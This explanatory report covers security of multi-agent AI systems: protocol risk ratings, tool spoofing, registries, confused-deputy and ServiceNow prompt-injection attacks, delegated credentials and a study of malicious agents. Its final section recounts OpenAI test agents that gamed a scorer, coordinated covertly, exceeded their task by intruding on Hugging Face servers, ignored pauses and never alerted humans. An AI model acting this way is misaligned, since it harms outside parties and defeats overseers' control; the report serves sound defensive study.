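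For each risk, the researchers scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two. They classed a product of 1 or 2 as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high. A moderately likely failure with severe consequences scores 2 × 3 = 6, so it is classed as high risk, as is a very likely failure with severe consequences.

ANP did best on the risks of joining, because its identifiers are unique and an agent can prove that it holds one. A2A came in the middle, because its logins limit the damage but nothing stops two agents from using the same name. MCP and Agora did worst. After updates, all four protocols had medium to high risk overall. These ratings are expert judgements based on specifications and design documents, not counts of real incidents, so they are better for finding gaps than for ranking products. The comparison's treatment of A2A cards as unsigned is also partly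 out of date, because v1.0 allows signatures, though a client still can't count on finding one.

Anbiaee and colleagues then tested what happens when there is no proof of who supplied a component. They connected an assistant that authorises payments through MCP to a legitimate payment server and an attacker's server, each offering a tool with the same name. They ran 100 trials and counted how often the assistant's software called the attacker's tool.

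When the software used the first matching tool on its list, it always called the tool from whichever server came first, whether that was the attacker's or the legitimate one. The same thing happened when the order depended on file names in a registry folder. When the software instead scored each tool's description against the task, it chose the attacker's tool either 0 or 100 times, depending on which server had put reassuring words in its description. When the attacker copied the legitimate description exactly, the software, breaking ties at random, chose the attacker's tool 52 times.

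The figures of 0 and 100 follow from the selection rules, so repeating the trials adds little, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment shows that software can follow MCP and still select the recipient of a payment request based on a tool's name, its place in a list or its wording. It does not estimate how often commercial assistants call the wrong tool. Anbiaee and colleagues propose using signatures to make the provider part of a tool's identity. A developer with only a few servers can get much of the same protection by hard-coding which server handles payments.

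### Keys, identifiers and registries

To verify a signed Agent Card, a client removes the signature and puts the remaining text into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter. It then checks the signature against the publisher's public key. The difficult part is obtaining the right key, because the signature block may contain the key's web address. A forger can sign a false card with a new key and supply that key's address, and the signature will pass the check. The client therefore has to compare the key with one it already trusts, or at least confirm that the key's address belongs to the company it expects. The A2A specification allows clients to keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require it.

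ANP's identifiers make it harder for one agent to pass as another, and no central authority has to assign them. But an identifier linked to a key doesn't reveal who created it. ANP agents also declare their own capabilities, so a correctly identified agent can still lie about what it can do. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that a malicious agent can claim valuable skills to attract work.

A registry can deal with both problems if someone checks the entries. Checking is fairly easy for a company that lists its own twenty agents, since it knows who built them. It's much harder for a public marketplace, which has to decide what evidence to accept from strangers and how often to repeat its tests. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* leaves the registration process to whoever runs the catalogue, so a listing may mean different things in different registries. A large registry is also a tempting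 target, because an attacker who changes one entry can redirect every client that relies on it.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) combines a registry with control over who may contact whom. According to *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026), each agent in SAGA is cryptographically linked to an owner, a person with a verifiable identity. The owner writes a contact policy stating which other agents may interact with their agent and for how long. A central service called the Provider keeps the registry and enforces the policies.

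Suppose the traveller's assistant wants to reach a hotel agent. It first asks the Provider, which checks the hotel's policy and, if contact is allowed, supplies a one-time key. The two agents use the key to create an access token for that assistant alone. The token expires after a set time or a maximum number of requests. The assistant must then ask the Provider for another key, which the Provider can refuse if the hotel has changed its policy.

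Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents in different parts of the world, using both local and cloud models, and report that it added little delay or computation and did not make the agents worse at their tasks. These results make SAGA more persuasive than untested proposals. Its short-lived tokens also limit how long a wrongly admitted agent can do harm, though the agent can still deceive its partner until its token expires. Owners also have to trust whoever runs the Provider, since a compromised Provider could block contacts or keep admitting an agent that an owner had excluded.

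### Reputation and operators with many identities

Since neither a signature nor a contact policy predicts behaviour, a marketplace might let clients rate the agents they use. Ratings give a client some evidence about an agent's conduct if they come from independent parties and the agent hasn't changed since it was rated, but either condition can fail.

Suppose a hotel agent has 20 genuine ratings that average 3 out of 5. Its operator creates 30 client agents and has each one make a booking and rate the hotel agent five stars. The average rises to (20 × 3 + 30 × 5) ÷ 50 = 4.2. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities to gain influence meant for many parties. The attack works even if every identity has its own key and every rating carries a valid signature. The same method could defeat a limit on requests per agent or a vote in which each agent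 counts once.

An operator can also behave well for a while, take money for rooms it doesn't have, and then escape its bad record by registering under a new name. Anbiaee and colleagues describe a related attack in which an agent or tool earns trust and then changes its behaviour, so that checks made at the start no longer protect anyone.

A registry can make such attacks more expensive by asking for a deposit. To deter theft, the deposit has to exceed what the operator could take before someone stops it. If a false hotel agent can accept 20 bookings at €450 before the first complaint leads to its removal, a deposit of less than €9,000 may leave it with a profit. An honest guesthouse might not be able to afford that. Giving newcomers little trust until they build up a record also favours established firms, and a patient attacker can wait until it is trusted.

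A more direct remedy is to count operators instead of agents. If the registry knows that one company runs all 30 clients, it can treat their ratings as one. SAGA would make this possible because it verifies owners, although a determined operator could evade the check by recruiting other people or setting up shell companies. A registry that wants to prevent the attack therefore has to find out who runs each agent.

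### The cost of identifying everyone

In SAGA, an agent goes to the Provider before contacting a new agent and again when its token expires, so the Provider could build a detailed history of who dealt with whom. Anyone who stole the records would have that history too. A traveller may not want a central register to record that her assistant booked a hotel, and she may care more when it contacts a clinic, a lawyer or a journalist.

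*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), proposes Agent Cards that reveal only selected fields. The card's issuer signs a fingerprint (hash) of each field instead of its readable text. The agent discloses the fields it chooses, and the recipient recalculates their hashes and compares them with the signed ones. An assistant could then prove that a licensed travel firm runs it without naming the firm.

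Two hotels that compared records might still recognise the same signed card and link the visits. Hiding the operator's name also makes it harder to tell whether 30 clients belong to one company. As a compromise, a registry could verify each operator privately and issue it a limited number of credentials that don't show its name. Hotels would learn less, but the registry would still hold the identities and need rules about when to reveal them, for example after a fraud.

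The IETF has not settled these questions. It has standardised the signature format that A2A uses for cards, but the agent-specific proposals are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents with no force as standards. This research draws on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) mainly for its 2012 guide to risk assessment, which Anbiaee and colleagues had to adapt because it predates such agents.

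*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), another IETF draft, from July, treats finding an agent and learning what it can do as one problem. It covers both agents that a developer configures in advance and those that a model looks up during a task. The second case is harder to secure. A developer can investigate the operators on a fixed list before deployment, but an agent that finds a new partner halfway through a booking has only seconds to decide whether to trust it, using whatever evidence the card and the registry provide.

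## What happens to permissions when a task is passed down a chain?

After an assistant confirms which hotel agent it is dealing with, it still has to decide what that agent may do. Software usually attaches permissions to a login or an access token, but the reason for granting them and any limits on their use may appear only in someone's instructions. When one agent hands a task to another, it tends to pass on the token intact, but often not the reason or the limits.

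### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the confused deputy problem in 1988 after a case at the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions and had no record of on whose behalf the compiler was writing.

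The same mistake occurs in software for agents, sometimes without anyone deceiving a language model. The MCP server for Grafana, a monitoring tool, holds its own access token. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) describes a confused-deputy flaw, rated 8.6 out of 10 for severity, that let an outsider with no login obtain that token by sending a crafted request. The outsider could also make the server use its own credentials to send requests to internal services. Grafana Labs has released a fix.

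A language model makes the problem harder to fix because it receives its principal's instructions and a stranger's text in one sequence. A chain of agents makes it harder still. Suppose a manager lets an assistant use salary records to prepare a budget. The assistant asks an analysis agent for a table of pay by team, and a publishing agent then posts the table on a page open to all staff. Nobody attacked the system and each agent acted within its own permissions, but the manager had approved the use of the records only for a budget.

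The manager's purpose disappeared as the agents passed the task on, just as a planted instruction can lose its origin. Yang and colleagues focus on whether the final action stays within the authority, purpose, resource and scope that someone originally allowed. The publishing agent could not have checked this, because the message it received contained the table but not the manager's purpose.

### How a support ticket borrowed an administrator's access

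ServiceNow sells software for IT support and other internal company services. Its Now Assist agents can read tickets, update records and send email. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni showed that a user with very few permissions could use these agents to read a ticket he was not allowed to open (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One categorised support tickets and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a low-privileged user who could submit tickets but not read other people's. That user submitted a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it to copy the contents of a protected ticket into the new one, with help from other agents if necessary.

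Later the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket. The agent couldn't copy records itself, so the platform found the record-management agent, which could. That agent read the protected ticket and copied its contents into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email information out of the system.

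Unless a company changes the setting, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction, so both agents were acting with the administrator's access. Some accounts describe a weak agent calling on stronger ones, but the record-management agent was stronger only in that its tools could edit records. Each step passed its own check because the user could write his own ticket, the administrator could read the protected ticket and update the new one, and the user could read his own ticket afterwards. To stop the copying, the system would have needed to detect that the request came from the user and not from the administrator.

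Three default settings made the attack possible. The language models that customers could choose supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another. Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and publishing an agent also made it discoverable. According to AppOmni, customers often don't realise their agents have been grouped. It advises them to split agents into small teams by task, so an agent that only reads tickets can't call on one that edits records.

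ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended. It updated its documentation but, as TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports, said it would not change the system. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers about the risk and credited Costello, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow did quickly fix another flaw after Costello's team at AppOmni showed that an attacker who knew only an account holder's email address could impersonate them.

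The distinction has some logic, because customers buy Now Assist partly so that its agents can find and help one another, while no customer wants impersonation. But if the behavior stays on because it is "as designed", each customer has to discover and change a setting that few of them chose. Costello argues that the feature should be off until a company turns it on, which would keep it available to those that want it.

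AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, and it reports demonstrations but no success rate. ServiceNow's reply still makes the finding more credible, because the company disputed only that the behaviour was a flaw, not that it occurred.

### Requests that cross from one protocol to another

Now Assist agents all run on one company's platform, but Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, studied requests that move between systems using different protocols. According to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, he demonstrated attacks in 2026 on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the security firm Rapid7, a French government digital service and the US federal government.

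In what Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, a planted instruction becomes an ordinary task, which then passes to a system that uses another protocol. That system trusts the request because it came from an internal agent, though it might have refused the same request from an outsider. In some cases this led to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact internal machines that outsiders can't reach.

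The flaws Infobae describes varied widely in severity. The one in Rapid7's tool scored 2.7 out of 10, and the company fixed it in September. The one in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to data, scored 8. The toolbox could follow a redirect to an internal address without checking where it led. Google fixed this by restricting which addresses the toolbox may contact and blocking unsafe ones.

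Markus Vervier, of the security firm X41 D-Sec, objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He has a point about how the attack begins, and the new name would be misleading if it implied a wholly new kind of attack.

The Google case suggests that neither description is complete. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, covers a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of the toolbox that matches the press accounts. According to the entry, either an attacker or a malicious prompt could supply the input that triggers it. An attacker with direct access would therefore not need to fool a model. Google's restriction on addresses also works whether or not a model has been fooled. Calling the case prompt injection might lead a developer to concentrate on training the model to resist malicious prompts, when fixing the code that sends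 requests was more reliable.

For the same reason, the score of 8 measures the danger of a faulty web component rather than the danger of trust between agents. The better evidence for Mohiuddin's argument is that a system accepts from an agent it works with what it would refuse from an unfamiliar one.

### Passing on €300 instead of €500

Suppose a user gives an assistant a credential to spend up to €500 on a weekend trip. The assistant needs to limit a hotel agent to spending up to €300, at one named hotel, within the next hour. The assistant could pass on this credential and explain the new limits in a message, or it could pass on a narrower credential that contains them.

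| | Full credential, limits in the message | Narrowed credential |
|---|---|---|
| Most that can be spent | €500, or the card's own limit if the €500 was also only an instruction | €300 |
| Who can receive the money | Any merchant | The named hotel |
| How long it works | Until the trip credential expires | One hour |
| If the hotel agent passes it on | The next agent can spend the full amount | The next agent can spend no more than €300, at the same hotel |

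An attacker who takes control of the hotel agent can use the full credential to pay their own shop. With the narrowed credential, the attacker can't collect anything without also controlling the hotel's account. Narrowing the credential also limits the loss from a bad purchase, but it doesn't prevent one. The hotel agent might still book the wrong dates, or pay €300 for a room worth €120, if that is within its limits.

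A limit that exists only in words also has to survive every handoff. Assume that an agent relays it correctly 95% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that the limit survives five handoffs is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a limit has a 5% chance of going wrong at each handoff, it is still correct about 77% of the time after five handoffs and 60% of the time after ten. The hotel task limits the amount, the merchant and the time. If each of these limits independently has a 5% chance of going wrong at every handoff, all three are still correct after five handoffs only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

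The 95% figure is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, and the assumption that handoffs are independent may also be wrong. If clearly worded limits always survived and vaguely worded ones always failed at the first handoff, 95% of limits would survive a chain of any length. An attacker who rewrote the limit would make the survival rate much lower. With a narrowed credential, none of this can raise the amount spent. If the last agent has the wrong limit and tries to spend €500, the payment service refuses.

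Limits on separate credentials can add up to more than the total budget. If the assistant gives €300 credentials to a hotel agent, a flight agent and a tour agent, each is within the €500 budget, but together they allow €900. A credential that only caps each charge at €300 has a similar weakness, because ten charges can come to €3,000. Someone has to keep a running total, usually the payment service, since it handles every charge.

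### Signed chains of authority

To enforce such limits, a payment service needs proof that the user set them. In *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues argue for authenticated delegation, in which a user grants an agent authority that has a defined scope and that others can verify. The service receiving a request needs to know who the user is, which agent is acting and what the user allowed that agent to do. An ordinary login often identifies only the user, so the service can't tell the user's own request from an agent's.

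A signed multi-hop token extends this along a chain. In the hotel example, the user signs a statement that the assistant may spend up to €500 on the trip. The assistant attaches its own signed statement, which gives the hotel agent up to €300 at the named hotel for an hour. The payment service checks both signatures and allows a charge only if it falls within both statements. If *Lₖ* is the spending limit at handoff *k*, the limit that applies at the end of the chain is:

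min(L₀, L₁, …, Lₙ)

An agent in the middle can therefore lower the limit but not raise it. If a compromised hotel agent writes €5,000 into the next statement, the payment service still applies the €300 limit. An agent can likewise remove merchants but not add them, because the service accepts only those on every list in the chain.

Existing web standards do only part of this job. The OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, published in 2020, lets a service swap a token for a narrower one and record which parties acted earlier. Under the standard, the recipient bases access decisions on the current party and treats the earlier ones as information only, so it may know the whole chain without using it. Since June 2025, MCP has forbidden servers to forward a client's token to another service, which rules out the most direct way of passing on full authority. Its July 2026 revision relies more on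 OAuth. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026) argues that this revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the services they run. Kale builds agent systems that use MCP, but the article is an opinion piece, not a test.

Users also need a way to withdraw authority. If a user cancels the trip ten minutes after the hotel agent gets its one-hour token, a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token for another 50 minutes. A service that checks with the issuer before each charge can stop immediately, but it depends on the issuer being available, and the issuer can see every purchase. Cancelling the user's original grant should also cancel everything derived from it. This works if the service checks the whole chain, but may fail if an agent has exchanged its token for a standalone one. Revocation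 can't reverse a payment or retrieve copied data, so short expiry times are still useful.

Payment schemes for agents apply these ideas to purchases. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, a mandate is a signed record of what a user has authorised. When the user is present, the merchant signs the contents and price of a basket, and then the user signs them too. When the user is away, the user signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and an expiry time, and the agent may buy only if they are met. The payment network receives a further mandate showing that an agent took part. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, can use a Stripe payment token that closely resembles the hotel agent's narrowed credential. The token works for one seller, up to a set amount, for a limited time.

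A signed basket is strong evidence that the user approved a particular room at a particular price. Conditions signed in advance are weaker evidence, because a malicious hotel listing can still steer the agent to the worst room that meets them. The user would then have an unwanted purchase made under a genuine mandate, and it would be unclear who is legally responsible for it.

### One malicious agent in a team of four

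Mandates and narrowed tokens restrict what an agent may do, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job dishonestly. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm such an agent can do when tasks pass from one agent to the next with no orchestrator. In the system it studies, each agent does the part it can, decides what remains and chooses which agent gets it. No agent sees the whole plan, and the user doesn't choose the route.

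In the experiments, teams of four agents worked on problems whose clues were split among the members, so that no agent could solve one alone. Each attack ran five times on each of 20 problems, with one agent chosen at random to be malicious. The teams used either gpt-6.1-sol, a proprietary model, or the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights are public. Without an attacker, the gpt-6.1-sol teams solved 91% of the problems and the Qwen teams 38%.

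| What the malicious agent does | Measured effect | gpt-6.1-sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the user's task | Correct answers that became wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Tells an honest agent to return a wrong answer | Correct answers that became wrong | 86% | 91% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | Correct answers that became wrong | 46% | 86% |
| Always delegates to the least capable agent | Running time | 2.7 times | 2.3 times |
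| Declares itself coordinator | Running time | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Pads the task with extra text | Text the models had to read | 7.7 times | 1.5 times |
| Asks another agent for its stored past tasks | Share of the relevant tasks leaked | 94% | 55% |

These figures cover only runs in which the task reached the malicious agent. With gpt-6.1-sol, the task reached the agent that rewrote it in 69% of the runs that a clean team got right. One malicious agent in an otherwise honest team would therefore have lost the user about 69% of the correct answers, not 100%.

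Rewriting the task is the clearest example of a limit being lost along the chain, because every later agent faithfully works on something the user never asked for. The leaked memories resemble ServiceNow's problem, because honest agents handed over private records when another agent asked. More training may help with some requests of this kind. When the malicious agent asked for another agent's system instructions, gpt-6.1-sol leaked 1% of the text and Qwen leaked 33%.

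To counter the attacks, Laws and colleagues had the user sign the original task, a list of agents allowed to work on it and a deadline. Each agent then signs its message, which includes a hash of the previous one. This lets each recipient check that nobody has altered the user's list or deadline, or changed or removed an earlier step. Runs with gpt-6.1-sol took about 45 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the models, so the checks added negligible delay.

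The signed record exposed an agent that rewrote the task while the work was under way. Other attacks, such as giving a false answer or choosing a poor delegate, follow the protocol, so a language model read the record afterwards and named a culprit. Across all 13 attacks, the two methods together included the malicious agent among the suspects 98% of the time on average. Four of the attacks left two suspects, because a broken link doesn't show which side broke it. A false intermediate result was the hardest attack to trace, at 83%.

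Laws and colleagues told the language model that exactly one agent was malicious and required it to choose one. The 98% is impressive, since a random guess in a team of four would be right 25% of the time, but it doesn't measure how often the same model would accuse an honest agent after a normal run, which a company would also want to know. The design also depends on malicious agents not working together, which is a strong assumption if one operator can register several of them.

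In the hotel booking example, the deadline would enforce the time limit, and the signed list would restrict the merchant if the hotel was itself an agent on the list. The protocol has no field for a spending limit, so the payment service would have to enforce the €300 cap. An audit might identify who misspent the money, but only after it had been spent.

### Does human approval solve the problem?

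Costello told AdExchanger that the only way to fix the ServiceNow problem is to put a person in the loop. AppOmni recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, where a user reviews each action before it happens. It says the attack works only when tools run without supervision. A hijacked agent can't approve its own actions in supervised mode, but human review may not be a complete solution.

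Whether a person approves an action depends largely on what they see. If the platform had shown Costello's administrator that it was about to copy a protected ticket into another user's ticket, the administrator would probably have refused. A request to "update record" would raise far less suspicion, especially since updating tickets is routine. AppOmni doesn't report testing whether administrators catch the attack in supervised mode. The malicious text may also influence an agent's description of its own action, so ordinary software should produce the description from the action itself.

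The number of approval requests also matters. In Laws and colleagues' experiment with gpt-6.1-sol, clean runs took about three steps. When the malicious agent declared itself coordinator, runs took about 12 times as many, or roughly 36. At 20 seconds per approval, a person reviewing every step would spend one minute on a clean run and 12 on an attacked one. Some people would notice something was wrong, but others would start approving requests without reading them. Costello accepts that supervision undercuts the automation customers are paying for.

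The right person may never be asked to approve a step. In a chain that crosses companies, the hotel's operator may approve its agent's use of a tool without knowing what the traveller wanted. The traveller can approve the final booking but cannot see the steps that produced it. An administrator can also lose supervision through a setting, such as one in ServiceNow, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any of them does.

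Approval works best when a person approves one specific action and the system cannot use that approval for anything else. A traveller who signs a basket showing the hotel, dates and €300 price has approved that purchase, and an agent that later changes the price needs a new signature. Similarly, in the ServiceNow case, agents could categorise tickets unsupervised but would have to ask the administrator before copying one user's data to another. This would interrupt the administrator far less often than requiring approval for every step, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are serious enough to need approval.

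## Do agents break rules together when nobody is attacking them?

Most of the failures described so far began with someone who wanted to misuse an agent. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and meant each one to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave one another notes and divided up the work. Most of them were looking for information about how OpenAI would score the test.

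OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. An outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day and drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

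### How a software store became a message board

Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. Agents could install software from a shared internal store, so one agent could see traces of what another had downloaded.

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the store asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found such notes the next day and started writing their own. OpenAI found that channels like this often begin by accident. An agent saves a file as a reminder to itself or to test a system. A second agent finds the file, infers that other agents are working too, and leaves messages for them in the same place.

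OpenAI's staff saw parts of this but did not realize where it could lead. An internal team noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to it, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the volume of agent activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

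By the next day the agents had a new board. In their test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. One agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in.

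The board spread mistakes as readily as discoveries. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it, and they could have earned a perfect score by submitting those flags. But agents had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

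### From a shared problem to a joint intrusion

The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger compute budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Other agents split its tasks and passed parts on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with this coordinator.

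The agents also developed working habits, such as naming an owner for shared files, asking others to hold off while a job was running, and allowing vetoes. These rules often failed. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one agent allowed only 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. After a case of accidental impersonation, some agents began signing their messages. As with Agent Cards, the signatures helped only those who checked them, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

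The intrusion grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it got private data from one of Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed the result, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

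Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents a week later. By then, agents running a different internal model had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's software store, and had used them to regain administrator access to the store.

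### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Most transcripts contained several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
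| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack lay outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that exploiting an outside company went beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A scan of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

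OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on, although the second agent had no authority to approve the attack either. Other agents refused to take part and called the activity unethical. One agent vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner because it considered the email social engineering, although that agent was probably taking part in the intrusion itself.

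The evidence on the agents' motives is weaker than the counts of agents and messages. Nobody could have read transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer. The falsifications they found were minor and easy to spot, but they might have missed more skilful ones.

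### How agents influenced one another

In July, agents on the board gained instructions, tools, encouragement and an audience at the same time, so their separate effects are hard to isolate. Peer pressure is easiest to see in cases where an agent had something to lose.

Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that promised to try to take down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If the experiment failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task. It tried to postpone the attempt by two hours, but a second agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut was against going ahead but that "continuity and fairness" favoured doing so, and it decided to proceed. The investigators did not establish whether it did.

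Peers could also hold an agent back. The agent that had proposed emailing the dataset's owner appears to have dropped the idea after a peer vetoed it. In both cases, an agent gave weight to a message from a peer that had no authority over it. Agents may have mistaken such messages for instructions. One researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate in certain cases could explain this.

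Related work suggests that agents can conform even in large groups. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* quotes the researcher De Marzo, who found that groups of the strongest models stayed coordinated with more than a thousand members, while informal human groups tend to break apart at a few hundred. However, agreeing on an opinion is a much smaller step than attacking a company.

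### Imitation, a blocked task or a common goal?

Agents might have joined the attack on 11 July because they were stuck, because they were copying others, or because they wanted to help the group. The number that joined doesn't show which, since any of these reasons could have led an agent to join. The explanations make different predictions about which agents start, when others follow, and what agents will give up.

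If blocked tasks were the cause, trouble should start among agents whose tasks had no apparent solution. It did. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

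(0.93 ÷ 198) / (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Time spent working may explain some of this difference, because agents were more likely to use the board the longer they worked, and an agent that can't solve its task keeps working. But the agent that opened the main board had already given up on the intended solution, and it was not copying anyone, since it was unaware of an earlier, smaller board.

Pressure can also lead a single agent to break rules. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Cheat When Operational Pressure Mounts, Research Shows* describes PropensityBench, a test from Scale AI and academic researchers that gives a model a task, some tools it may use and others it is forbidden to use. Models used the forbidden tools in 18.6% of cases when they had plenty of time and steps, and more than twice as often when these ran short.

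Imitation explains how the attack spread better than how it started. The jump from 20% to more than 90% may reflect imitation, but the agents had also just learned that the attack worked, and an agent indifferent to its peers might have joined for that reason alone. At least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue, but the table of motives has no category for following others, so it can't show how common this was.

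Agents with a common goal may be loyal to one another, or they may only have an interest in the same outcome. The stuck agents all wanted to fool the same scorer, so any of them could gain from another's discovery without any loyalty between them. Pricing agents in rival shops could have a similar interest in high prices. The 97 agents that wanted information about the scorer fit the second meaning well.

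Some agents took risks that could only help others, which could suggest the stronger claim that they valued the group for its own sake. They volunteered for experiments that might end their own runs, and recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to agree. But many of these volunteers had already concluded that they would fail. One with a very large budget left wrote that its own prospects might be near zero, which made the sacrifice "rational". Agents that shared their findings just before finishing gave up even less.

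Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports stronger evidence of loyalty from researchers at two University of California campuses. In their experiments, models used deception, data theft and sabotage to stop other models from being shut down, which the researchers call "peer preservation". This doesn't fit the July incident well, because the agents there urged one another to risk shutdown for the sake of information.

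The evidence suggests that the agents started looking for a way round the rules because their tasks were blocked. Their shared interest in the scorer gave them a reason to cooperate, and some agents that would have held back alone may have joined in because others did. Loyalty to the group has the least support as an explanation.

Training may have caused all of this behaviour. OpenAI had trained the model that drove the incident to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and reinforced its use of improvised channels. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased during one of the training runs. Only OpenAI has reported these findings, because the outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root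 cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work.

The clearest way to separate the explanations would be to give the same model solvable and unsolvable tasks, with and without letting it see other agents. That is difficult for the July incident because OpenAI has restricted access to the main model, and Wijk and colleagues could not run it.

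### Would the same thing happen outside a test?

OpenAI had switched off many of the protections it uses in its products because the test was meant to measure what the models could do. The agents did not get a commercial agent's instructions to stay within its task, and no second model reviewed their risky actions. The company also gave some agents far larger budgets than customers can buy. About 95% of the agents involved ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

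When OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's software and instructions, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The company calls its experiments of this kind preliminary. They also measure a model's general tendency, which may not predict what an agent does once hundreds of others have begun an attack.

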